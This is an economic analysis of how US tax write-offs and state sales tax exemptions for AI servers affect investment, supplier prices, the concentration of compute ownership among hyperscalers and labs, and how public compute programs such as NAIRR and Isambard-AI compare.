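*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) followed US factories from 1997 to 2011, using confidential census data. It compared the third of factories that stood to gain most from early tax deductions with the rest. Investment rose by 15.8% more in the first group, and by 2011 its capital stock had grown by 7.8% more. The larger capital stock shows that factories added equipment instead of just buying the same machines earlier. Employment rose by 9.5% more in the first group, but average pay and productivity didn't rise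 more.

### Why the estimates differ

The 1.4% and 17% estimates measure different things, so they may not conflict. The Congressional Research Service estimated the change in total business investment. Zwick and Mahon measured how much more one group of companies invested than another, so their method misses anything that affects both groups. If the tax break raised equipment prices or interest rates for everyone, total investment would have risen by less than their figures suggest.

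Their main estimates also weight small and large firms equally. The largest 5% of firms in the sample made more than 60% of the investment, and their response was close to what earlier studies had found. Deductions were also worth more then, because the corporate tax rate was 35% instead of 21%. And because the tax break was temporary, companies had a reason to invest quickly that the permanent write-off of 2025 doesn't give them.

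Researchers disagree even about how much a given law reduced the user cost. In a 2025 study of the 2017 tax cuts, Hartley and co-authors found a much higher elasticity than the Congressional Research Service uses. The agency suspects they made an error in how they treated power plants and other structures owned by utilities. Hartley and co-authors calculated that the user cost of these structures fell by 10%, while the agency's model shows a 1% rise because regulated utilities lost their early deductions. Investment in these structures grew for other reasons, which could have made companies in general look more responsive to taxes than they are. The agency also cites a 2025 review by the economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, which gives an elasticity range of 0.25 to 0.75, close to the agency's own.

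### From ordinary equipment to AI servers

The large effects that Zwick and Mahon found probably don't carry over to AI servers. Tax law already lets companies deduct the cost of computers quickly, so Zwick and Mahon used industries that bought mostly short-lived equipment like this as their comparison group. In their example of a $1 million computer purchase, deducting half the cost immediately raised the present value of the tax savings by only $20,000, or 2% of the price, even with a 35% tax rate.

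A company short of cash might still respond, because first-year tax savings in the same example rose from $70,000 to $210,000. For the $1 billion cluster in the user cost calculation, today's write-off moves $168 million of tax savings into the first year.

Until recently, the cash from the write-off would hardly have mattered to the hyperscalers, which could pay for their data centers from their own profits. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five companies (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) are on course to spend more on capital projects in 2026 than their operations bring in, for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private credit. As borrowing becomes harder or more expensive, the cash from the write-off becomes more valuable to them. They still have much better access to money than the small firms that responded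 most in Zwick and Mahon's data.

Neoclouds and model developers are more likely to be short of cash, but many can't use the write-off yet because they don't make a profit. Judging by how loss-making firms behaved in Zwick and Mahon's study, a deduction in a future year will do little to change these companies' plans.

The employment results from factories apply even less well to data centers. Factories hired more production workers to run the new machines, but a data center can replace a whole generation of servers without adding many staff.

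For AI servers, the Congressional Research Service's range is a better starting point than the larger estimates. With an elasticity of 0.6, the write-off's 3.2% cut in user cost would lead companies to buy about 1.9% more servers. On $1 billion of purchases, that is $19 million of extra servers for a $26 million tax break, so each extra dollar of servers costs the Treasury about $1.40. Across the range, the cost runs from about 90 cents to $2.70. These figures assume that sellers don't raise their prices.

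### Whether sellers raise their prices

Goolsbee (1997), in *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods*, used US data from 1962 to 1988 to estimate that a 10% investment tax credit raised equipment prices by 3.5–7%. The increase lasted for several years, and wages rose for workers who made the equipment. He put the short-run elasticity of supply at around 1. If the elasticity of demand is also 1, half of the credit should go into higher prices, a rise of 5%, which is near the middle of his range.

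Goolsbee's result would also explain why many studies find that investment barely responds to tax breaks. Companies may be quite willing to buy more equipment when it gets cheaper, but if prices rise, they don't get the full discount.

Other economists soon disputed the finding. Whelan (1999), at the Federal Reserve, argued that Congress had happened to change the tax rules at times when equipment makers' costs were changing. After he accounted for those costs, he found no relationship between tax incentives and equipment prices. Hassett and Hubbard (1998), in *Are Investment Incentives Blunted by Changes in Prices of Capital Goods?*, looked at the world market and concluded that most countries, probably including the United States, could buy much more equipment without raising its price.

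The most thorough challenge to Goolsbee's result is *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives* (2017). House, Mocanu and Shapiro reproduced his result with his original data, but when they used revised data and extended the period to 1959–2009, the effect on equipment prices mostly disappeared. A subsidy worth 1% of the price raised purchases of equipment by 1.8–2.0% but US production by only about 1.1%. Imports supplied much of the difference. They grew from less than 5% of US equipment investment in 1967 to more than half in 2015, so buyers now have many more suppliers to choose from.

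House and colleagues acknowledge that Congress sometimes changes investment incentives in response to the economy, which could bias their estimates, but for ordinary equipment their later evidence is stronger than Goolsbee's. They left computers out of these estimates because technical progress had changed computer prices so much. If their estimate for purchases applied to AI servers anyway, the write-off would raise sales by about 5% instead of 1.9%.

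AI accelerators may be closer to the exceptions that Goolsbee identified than to the average machine. Price increases in his data were largest for equipment with long order backlogs, little competition from imports, and many buyers who could use the tax break. Many accelerator buyers can use it, since most of the spending is in the United States and the largest buyers are profitable. The country imports most of its servers, but imports keep prices down only if foreign producers have spare capacity. When buyers everywhere depend on the same few factories, American companies can't escape a shortage by ordering from abroad.

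Imports also affect how much of the benefit stays in the country. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, assumes that companies import 75% of the extra goods and services they buy for data centers, including about 90% of the computers. He therefore estimates that the buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. These import figures don't show who earned the profit. Nvidia is American, so some of what a company pays for a server assembled abroad comes back to the United States.

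### Shortages of memory, packaging and power

Several inputs to AI hardware are scarce in 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that prices have surged for some goods that data centers need, including memory chips. Prices may keep rising for a time, they write, as demand exceeds production capacity. The increases have pushed up overall US inflation. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, had already reported in May that higher costs were raising the prices of consumer electronics.

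AI companies can get more memory chips even when total production barely grows, because they can outbid phone makers, who also need them. Supply to AI companies is therefore more flexible than total supply. In such a market, the cost of a server subsidy falls partly on people who never use the servers. Suppose a tax break leads cloud companies to order 2% more servers while memory factories are at full capacity. The extra servers get built only because phone makers give up some memory, and every buyer pays more for memory. Memory makers keep the price increase as profit because their costs haven't changed.

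Packaging is another possible bottleneck. If it is the step with the least capacity, making more processors or memory chips won't produce more accelerators, and a server subsidy will mostly raise what buyers will pay for packaging capacity. A new packaging plant would help more, but Amkor's plant in Arizona won't start production until 2028.

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that access to reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matters as much to the growth of AI as advances in models and chips. He puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI at about $8.2 billion, around two-thirds of it for computing equipment. A 6% sales tax exemption would save the owner about $330 million on the first set of servers. If several companies want the same site because few others have enough power, each can offer up to $330 million more for it than without the exemption. Most of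 the money could then go to the landowner or the developer who secured the power connection.

A company with little competition can keep part of a subsidy even without a shortage. Suppose one chip designer has the whole market and can supply as many accelerators as buyers want at a cost of $30 each. No customer would pay more than $170, and sales rise steadily as the price falls below that. The designer earns the most by charging $100, halfway between $30 and $170. If the government gives buyers $6 per accelerator, the most any customer would pay rises to $176 and the designer's best price rises to $103, so the designer keeps half the subsidy.

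Nvidia's position is weaker than that because customers can also use Google's TPUs and other chips, and the split would change with a different pattern of demand. Nvidia's profit margin alone can't show whether it keeps some of the subsidy, because a company can earn a high margin with or without one. That depends on whether the tax break makes its prices higher than they would otherwise be.

Goolsbee, Whelan, and House and colleagues all used data from before the AI boom, and none measured who gains from a subsidy for GPUs. Such a study would be difficult because the federal write-off changed for every US buyer at the same time, and a state exemption affects too little of world demand to move GPU prices noticeably. Researchers would also need the prices that large customers negotiate in private. For now, the case that suppliers keep much of the benefit rests on strong signs of scarcity and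 on older evidence about equipment with long backlogs, which economists still dispute.

### Whether cloud customers pay less

If chip suppliers don't take the whole subsidy, the companies that own the servers can keep what remains or pass it on to customers. A cloud provider whose customers want more servers than it has has no reason to lower its prices when its tax bill falls, because it can already rent out everything at the current price. Once servers are plentiful, competition pushes rental prices down toward the cost of providing them, so a tax break that lowers that cost should eventually lower prices too.

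Even if the whole benefit of the write-off reaches a model developer that spends $1 billion a year on rented computing power, the developer saves at most $32 million, or 3.2% of its bill. The actual saving would be smaller because the rent also covers electricity and buildings. During a shortage the developer might save nothing, while a hyperscaler that trains models on its own servers gets the tax break directly.

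### How much of the boom tax policy explains

Senator Wyden's staff argue that companies would build data centers without tax breaks, and the timing of the boom mostly supports their argument. Furman compared spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment with its trend from 2015 to 2022. Spending rose above the trend in mid-2024, a year before Congress restored the full write-off. By the third quarter of 2026, it exceeded the trend by 1.3% of GDP.

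The write-off was shrinking when the boom began, from 80% of the cost of equipment in 2023 to 40% at the start of 2025. Some companies may have expected Congress to restore the full amount, but that would also have given them a reason to wait before buying.

Spending continued to grow quickly after the law passed. Van Nieuwerburgh's five companies spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion. The law can explain only a small part of the doubling forecast for 2026. Without it, companies could still have written off 20% of the cost immediately that year, so the law reduced the user cost of servers by about 2.6%. At an elasticity of 0.6, that implies about 1.5% more servers, or about 4% with the stronger response that House and colleagues found.

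Investment in other industries is another rough test of whether the tax law is driving the boom. Most business equipment gets the same write-off as servers, so the law should be raising spending on that equipment too. Furman finds that private investment other than data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. His measure includes housing, which the write-off doesn't cover. But spending on factory construction, adjusted for building costs, also fell by 22% over the past year, even though the 2025 law lets manufacturers write off new factories at once. Higher interest rates may have held back some of this investment, and Furman's analysis suggests that the AI boom is helping to push rates up.

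State sales tax exemptions can't explain the sudden rise in spending either, because 28 states already had them by 2019. They may still make total spending somewhat larger. If sellers don't raise their prices, a company that gets both the write-off and a 6.25% sales tax exemption pays about 8.9% less per year to own a server than a company with neither. The next table gives estimates, from the pass-through formula, of how many extra servers would be built if both tax breaks covered the whole market.

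| Elasticity of supply | Extra servers, demand elasticity 0.3 | Extra servers, demand elasticity 0.6 | Extra servers, demand elasticity 0.9 | Suppliers' share of the benefit, demand elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 2.7% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 0% |
| 1 (Goolsbee's estimate) | 2.1% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 38% |
| 0.2 (severe shortage) | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 75% |

The two tax breaks therefore probably account for 1% to 8% of US spending on AI servers, with the lower half of that range more likely in the shortages of 2026. The elasticity of demand could be higher than 0.9 if Goolsbee was right that rising prices had hidden companies' willingness to buy. But with supply as tight as in the bottom row, even an elasticity of 2 would give only 1.6% more servers, and suppliers would keep about 90% of the benefit.

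Furman puts total US spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year. If 65% of that goes on servers and networking equipment, as at Google, a 3% effect would add roughly $16 billion of hardware a year. That is enough for several large AI clusters, but it is a small part of the overall boom.

The tax breaks could have a larger effect after the boom. When demand cools, chipmakers will have spare capacity, so less of the money will go to suppliers. More projects will also be close to breaking even, so a saving of a few percent will make more of them worth building. A shortage is therefore the worst time to subsidize buyers if a government wants to add hardware at the lowest cost per server.

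## Whether subsidies concentrate computing power in fewer firms

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They also buy the most servers, so they collect most of the money from tax breaks on servers, but those tax breaks don't necessarily make them more dominant.

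### Who owns AI compute

Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that could do as many calculations per second. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranked Google as the largest owner, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power they rent abroad.

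China's share is larger when Epoch AI counts chips by where they end up instead of who owns them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could draw, and from that how many Huawei chips it held. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much computing power. Inner Mongolia is one of the provinces that cut electricity bills by up to half for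 large data centers with Chinese chips. Cheap power has not closed the gap, which Cottier and Bye attribute to US export controls that have left Huawei's chips behind Nvidia's.

The companies that own the hardware are often not the ones that train models on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the hardware |
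|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Google, Amazon |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

Together the five AI developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, roughly 30% of the world's total. OpenAI was probably the largest user, though the estimates are uncertain enough that Google DeepMind may have been ahead. OpenAI owned very little of the hardware it used, so a tax break could concentrate the ownership of computing power without changing who uses it.

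### Dollars received and market share

Suppose large companies buy $80 billion of servers a year, small companies buy $20 billion, and the government gives everyone a 5% discount. Large companies get about $4 billion of the subsidy and small companies about $1 billion. If every company buys 0.6% more for each 1% off the price, purchases rise to $82.4 billion and $20.6 billion. Large companies receive 80% of the money, but their share of purchases stays at 80%.

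Their share changes only if the discount or the response to it differs between the two groups.

| Who gets the 5% discount | Large companies buy | Small companies buy | Large companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $82.4 billion | $20.6 billion | 80.0% |
| Everyone, but small companies get only half | $82.4 billion | $20.3 billion | 80.2% |
| Large companies only | $82.4 billion | $20.0 billion | 80.5% |
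| Everyone, and small companies respond twice as strongly | $82.4 billion | $21.2 billion | 79.5% |

Even a discount that excludes small companies completely lowers their share of servers by only half a percentage point. Their share falls by the same amount in a shortage, but the discount hurts them more. If chipmakers can't produce extra servers, large companies use their discount to outbid small ones, which end up with about $19.5 billion worth instead of $20 billion.

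The effect could be larger if customers switch easily between cloud providers, because the 0.6 figure doesn't measure how much business a provider with a 5% cost advantage can take from its rivals. If large companies' purchases rose by 5% for every 1% discount that only they received, their share would reach about 83%. Customers can't switch that freely while most providers are sold out, so an uneven subsidy may concentrate the market more after the shortage ends.

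The five hyperscalers' share rose by eight percentage points in less than two years, more than any of these examples would produce, and the federal write-off was shrinking for most of that time. A much simpler explanation is that the largest companies had the money to buy far more hardware. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that the capital spending of six companies (the same five and SpaceX) has tripled since the start of 2025, to a rate of $1 trillion a year.

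### A hyperscaler and a loss-making lab

A write-off is most valuable to a company that owes tax. Brosy made this point about factory buildings in *House Budget Bill Would Lower Taxes for Some US Manufacturers*, and it applies to servers too.

Suppose a hyperscaler and an AI lab each buy a $1 billion cluster, and both need a return of 8% a year. The hyperscaler owes plenty of tax. The lab is losing money and won't owe any until year 6, when it will have enough profit to use all the deductions it has carried forward.

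| | Hyperscaler | Loss-making lab |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved in the first year with the write-off | $210 million | 0 |
| Present value of all tax savings with the write-off | $210 million | $143 million |
| Present value of all tax savings under the five-year rule | $184 million | $143 million |
| Gain from the write-off | $26 million | 0 |

The lab gains nothing from the write-off because it can't use any deductions before year 6. By then, the ordinary five-year rule would have given it the same total deductions.

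The table overstates the lab's disadvantage. While the lab is losing money, it also pays no tax on what the cluster earns. Those earnings reduce the losses it carries forward, so it pays the tax on them later. With this delay included, the hyperscaler's cluster has to earn $353 million in its first year to break even, and the lab's about $367 million. Without the write-off, the hyperscaler would need $365 million and the lab would still need about $367 million. The write-off widens the gap from less than 1% to about 4%.

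The gap depends on how long the lab waits. It is about 2% if the lab starts to owe tax one year after buying the cluster, and it peaks at about 4% for a wait of four to six years. It shrinks for longer waits, because a company that never owes tax has no use for deductions. The wait may also be longer than a company expects, since past losses can cancel only 80% of its taxable profit in any year.

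If a lab buys 0.6% fewer servers for each 1% increase in their cost, as above, a 4% cost disadvantage would lead it to buy about 2.4% fewer than it would with the hyperscaler's tax position. This disadvantage is small for a lab whose computing power grows severalfold in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025.

At least one independent lab, Anthropic, is now profitable, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion and explains that a reported loss of about $80 billion came from revaluing notes as its share price rose. A newly profitable company may still owe little tax while it uses up earlier losses.

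The tax position of these labs will matter more as they buy their own hardware. Anthropic told investors that it was developing its own data center infrastructure, partly to depend less on cloud providers. It plans to lease the buildings but buy some of the computing equipment, and Klein expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to become large direct buyers.

### Advantages of size

A company that buys $20 million of servers for its own small data center in Texas falls below the minimum investment for the state's sales tax exemption, so it pays 6.25% more than a hyperscaler for the same machine. This difference is bigger than the one the write-off creates, and it matters most to small cloud companies and ordinary businesses that run their own servers, since a lab with a $1 billion cluster would meet the minimum in any state.

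Large companies also borrow more cheaply. If a hyperscaler needs a return of 6% a year and a neocloud needs 12%, a $1 billion cluster has to earn the hyperscaler $333 million in its first year to break even, before taxes, and the neocloud $393 million. This 18% gap would exist without any subsidy, and it is much larger than the differences tax breaks create. The write-off narrows the gap slightly if the neocloud has enough taxable profit to use it, because the write-off cuts the user cost by 4.4% at a required return of 12% but by only 2.5% at 6%.

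Large companies spend a smaller share of their tax savings on advice. Suppose advisers charge $300,000 to secure an exemption from a 6% sales tax and keep the necessary records. A company that buys $10 million of servers saves $600,000 and spends half of that on advice. A company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $600 million and, for the same fee, spends 0.05% of that on advice.

A large company can also more easily risk making claims that the tax authorities might reject. *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers*, from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), criticizes Meta for claiming the federal research credit on equipment in its data centers. Gioino (2026), in *An $8 billion Treasury break helped bring Meta's tax rate to 2%*, reports that senators have asked Meta to justify these claims, and that Meta says the facilities require real experimentation. ITEP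 also points to $2.8 billion in tax breaks that Meta has claimed but can't count in its accounts, because the tax authorities would probably reject them in an audit. Some of these claims may be sound, but a small company would have to think harder before risking a long dispute over similar claims.

Companies that reserved chips early may benefit more from a subsidy than newcomers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a company with an established cloud business can reserve scarce processors and spread its fixed costs over many services. Suppose the government introduces a 6% subsidy during a shortage and chip prices rise by 5%. A hyperscaler that has already agreed a fixed price saves the full 6%, while a newcomer that buys at the new price saves only about 1%.

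Independent labs can also reserve computing power early if they have enough money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Companies too small to promise a supplier years of orders are the most likely to miss out.

### Leasing, refunds and neoclouds

Leasing can give a loss-making lab the benefit of a write-off it can't use. A profitable company buys the $1 billion cluster, takes the write-off and rents the servers to the lab. The owner can break even on rent of $353 million in the first year, before other costs, while the lab would need to earn $367 million to break even if it owned the cluster. The two companies can divide the $14 million difference. The lab gets most of it if several owners compete for its business, but may get none if servers are scarce.

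A bank or leasing company with taxable profits could own the servers instead of a hyperscaler, as long as it bears some real risk that they will lose value. Otherwise the tax authorities may treat the lease as a sale to the lab.

Because of leasing, the write-off can concentrate ownership more than use. If a lab stops buying servers and rents the same number from a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler's share in Epoch AI's ownership data rises, but the lab trains its models on as much hardware as before. Other companies use some of the machines in the hyperscalers' 71% share. However, a lab that rents gives up some control and may be renting from a competitor. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and develops its own Gemini models.

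Congress can avoid much of this problem by paying the credit in cash to companies that owe no tax, as it does for chip factories. With a refundable 35% credit on servers, like the one OpenAI asked for, the hyperscaler and the lab would each get $350 million. If the credit weren't refundable, the lab would wait five years for its $350 million, making it worth only about $238 million today. The lost $112 million is 11% of the cluster's price, a much bigger disadvantage than the write-off creates. A refundable credit costs the government more, however. A sales tax exemption also works for a company with no profit.

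Neoclouds give customers more suppliers of computing power to choose from. OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds. Hyperscalers use them too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has a deal with CoreWeave and that Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. A subsidy that reaches neoclouds can therefore increase competition, although many of them can't use the write-off until they become profitable.

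New companies can also gain ground faster in this industry than in most. The AI computing power that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that rate, chips sold in the past 12 months make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold, so a company that buys heavily for a year or two can catch up with one that started much earlier. SpaceX has expanded so quickly that it now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google.

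Small firms responded more strongly than large ones to earlier write-offs. If the same were true for AI servers, the write-offs would reduce concentration. This probably applies only to small companies with taxable profits, since firms with tax losses didn't respond.

### The corporate minimum tax and Meta's accounts

Since 2023, the largest companies, those with average profits above $1 billion a year, have also faced a federal minimum tax, which can reduce the benefit they get from tax breaks. They pay either their ordinary tax or 15% of the profit in their published accounts, after some adjustments, whichever is higher.

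The National Taxpayers Union's *Corporate Investment Is Undermined by Tax Rules* argues that the minimum tax undercuts the write-off by taxing investments that Congress tried to keep tax-free. This is truer of research spending than of servers, because the law lets companies subtract their tax depreciation on equipment, including the first-year write-off, before they calculate the 15% minimum tax.

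For example, suppose a company earns $11 billion before depreciation and buys $6 billion of servers. The write-off reduces its profit to $5 billion for both the ordinary tax and the minimum tax. Its ordinary tax is $1.05 billion and its minimum is $750 million, so the minimum tax doesn't affect it. If it also has $3 billion of research deductions that count only for ordinary tax, its ordinary tax falls to $420 million. The minimum stays at $750 million, so the company pays $330 million more than it would without the minimum tax. It can use that $330 million to reduce its ordinary tax in later years, but not below each year's minimum.

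Meta's accounts show how large this effect can be and how quickly it can change. The 2025 tax law gave Meta bigger deductions, and the company expected to owe the minimum tax as a result, so it might never be able to use some of the tax savings it had recorded for future years. Meta took a one-time charge of $15.93 billion, of which $14.03 billion was for those savings, according to the *Income Taxes* note in its annual accounts.

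The charge raised Meta's reported tax rate to 87% in the third quarter of 2025. In the same announcement, Meta (2025) told investors to expect much lower federal cash tax payments. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law* described the charge as a $16 billion cut in Meta's gains from the new law.

A tax benefit soon offset about half of the charge. Meta (2026) recorded the $8.03 billion benefit in the first quarter of 2026, after the Treasury issued a notice that changed how the minimum tax treated some research costs from earlier years. Meta's reported tax rate for that quarter was −23%. By the third quarter it had returned to 24%, according to the company's latest results.

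These rates include estimates of tax for other years, which can change when the law does, so they do not measure how much tax Meta paid. For 2025 as a whole, Meta reported $25.5 billion of tax, but $18.8 billion of that was deferred. ITEP calculates that Meta paid 3.5% of its profits in federal income tax that year. Amazon also reported more tax than it paid, because the reported figure includes tax that the write-off has postponed. National Taxpayers Union gives Amazon's 2025 tax bill as $1.2 billion and its reported tax rate as 19.6%.

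The minimum tax should reduce the advantage of the largest companies, because smaller ones don't have to pay it, but it mostly preserves the write-off for servers and has raised little money. According to the National Taxpayers Union, it had brought in just over $500 million, compared with an original estimate of about $35 billion.

### Compute as a barrier to entry

Competition authorities have paid more attention to contracts between cloud providers and AI labs than to tax breaks. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested in the labs, and the labs had agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it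 harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it harder for the labs to switch providers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the labs.

The report didn't examine hardware subsidies, but its findings are relevant to them. When a lab commits to one cloud provider, it has less power to demand a share of the provider's tax savings. The lab's spending also helps pay for servers that the provider owns and writes off.

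In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra explain why the market for AI models might become more concentrated. A developer has to pay for training before it has any customers, and the more customers it gets, the lower that cost is per customer. They worry that one company could pull so far ahead that others can't catch up, and that companies could use their control of chips or cloud services to gain an advantage in AI models. They also describe fierce competition among the leading developers. They don't estimate how tax breaks for hardware affect any of this.

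Marciniak addresses subsidies more directly, arguing that public support for AI infrastructure should come with conditions, including rules about access. He reports that European competition authorities think established companies could use access to computing power to shut out rivals. He also cites Ahmed and Wahed's study of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, which found that large technology companies and elite universities published a growing share of the papers as deep learning spread. Unequal access to computing power appeared to be an important reason. But Marciniak acknowledges that rented computing power, smaller models and models that anyone can download have made it easier for newcomers to compete. Like Korinek and Vipra, he doesn't measure how subsidies affect market shares.

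A newcomer can start by renting hardware instead of building a data center, but it still needs enough money to pay the rent. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, so a newcomer needs more and more of it to match them.

A subsidy that everyone can use should make it easier to enter the market, but less so if the leading labs respond by using more computing power. If training a competitive model takes $1 billion of computing power, a 5% discount reduces the cost to $950 million. If the leading labs then use 5% more computing power, a newcomer that wants to match them has to do the same, and its cost rises to $997.5 million.

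## Public computing centers and compute vouchers

A university laboratory or a three-person start-up gains little from a tax break on servers, because it doesn't buy them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Governments help such users in two main ways. They can own or rent machines and give out time on them, or pay part of a user's cloud bill, usually through a compute voucher. Suppose a start-up needs $100,000 of GPU time. If a public center accepts its application, the start-up gets the time for free. With a 50% voucher, it rents from a commercial provider and pays $50,000 itself. The government doesn't need a public machine to offer the voucher, but the voucher only helps a start-up that can find the other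 $50,000.

### The main programs

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pools contributions from federal agencies, which supply supercomputer time and data, and from companies, which supply cloud credits and access to models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads NAIRR, counts more than 800 research projects since the pilot began in 2024. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center to turn the pilot into a permanent service, according to Bruch (2026) of the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the operations center. The award pays for coordination, training and a website, so it adds little computing power.

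Two states have their own programs. New York launched Empire AI in 2024, with more than $400 million in public and private money for a computing center that the state's universities share. California passed a law in 2025 to plan a public cloud called CalCompute, but building it depends on future funding.

The European Union had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories" by October 2025. These are public supercomputing centers with support staff, where start-ups and small companies can get free computing time. The EU also plans up to five "gigafactories", which would be funded with public and private money and hold about 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

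Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) started with two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and has since added a third, Zenith. The government plans to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

India and Canada rely more on private suppliers. India's government negotiates prices with companies that own GPUs and pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users. Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, which opened in 2025, pays up to two-thirds of a small company's bill from a Canadian cloud provider, or up to half if the provider is foreign.

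Chinese cities also subsidize computing bills. Qian, Mehra and Liu report in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2025) that Beijing covers up to 30% of a company's computing costs and Shenzhen up to 50%. Shanghai and Chengdu have similar programs. If every recipient in Shenzhen got the maximum rate, the city's annual subsidy budget of 500 million yuan (about $70 million) would support a billion yuan of computing.

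| Program | What the user pays | Size |
|---|---|---|
| US, NAIRR | Nothing | More than 800 projects since 2024 |
| New York, Empire AI | Member universities share the costs | More than $400 million at launch |
| California, CalCompute | Not yet decided | Still at the planning stage in 2025 |
| EU, AI factories | Nothing, for start-ups and small companies | 19 sites chosen by October 2025 |
| EU, gigafactories | Not yet decided | Up to five, with about 100,000 chips each |
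| UK, AIRR | Nothing for the computing time, but companies must fund other project costs | Three supercomputers, the largest with 5,448 GPUs |
| India | About 65 rupees (under $1) per GPU-hour | About 38,000 GPUs by late 2025 |
| Canada, AI Compute Access Fund | At least a third of the bill | C$300 million |
| Beijing | At least 70% of the bill | 100 million yuan a year |
| Shenzhen | At least 50% of the bill | 500 million yuan a year |

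All of these programs offer far less compute than a hyperscaler has. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to SETsquared's *Applications open for Bristol's Isambard-AI* (2025), and each is roughly as powerful as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than 900 times Isambard-AI's total.

NAIRR is no larger than Isambard-AI. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, a blog post from a grant-services company, puts NAIRR's total capacity at about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 billion billion calculations per second. If that figure is for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals roughly 4,000 H100s. Even India's 38,000 GPUs, many of them less powerful than an H100, amount to less than 1% of Google's fleet.

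The planned expansions would narrow the gap. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have about 2% of the computing power Google had at the end of 2025. One gigafactory would also have about 2% if its chips were no better than H100s. Newer chips would raise these figures, but Google is buying newer chips too.

### How applicants are chosen

Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three main routes to Isambard-AI. UKRI, Britain's national research funder, offers researchers from universities, companies and other UK organizations up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months. Small companies can apply for up to 20,000 over the same period, and larger projects for 50,000 to 1.4 million over six or twelve months. An award of 10,000 GPU-hours is enough to run four or five GPUs around the clock for three months, about as many GPUs as the typical academic in the 2024 survey already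 had. An award of 1.4 million is enough to run 160 GPUs for a year.

The *AI open access call* (2026) set the rules for the latest round of large awards and offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Applicants review one another's proposals, up to five each, and UKRI rejects anyone who fails to submit their reviews on time. It puts applicants in separate pools so that nobody can improve their ranking by marking down a rival. It then sorts the proposals into three tiers and gives the top tier priority. If there isn't enough computing time for all the proposals in the top and middle tiers, UKRI can use a lottery to choose among them.

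A lottery can be a reasonable way to distribute a scarce resource because reviewers often can't tell two good proposals apart, and trying to do so takes time. Applications closed on July 17, and the first projects could start on August 24, whereas the process can take months at older British facilities. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed people at seven British organizations that run or fund research computing. Some described reviews that took 60–100 hours of staff time. The paper concludes that this manual review, more than a lack of hardware, kept the facilities from serving more users.

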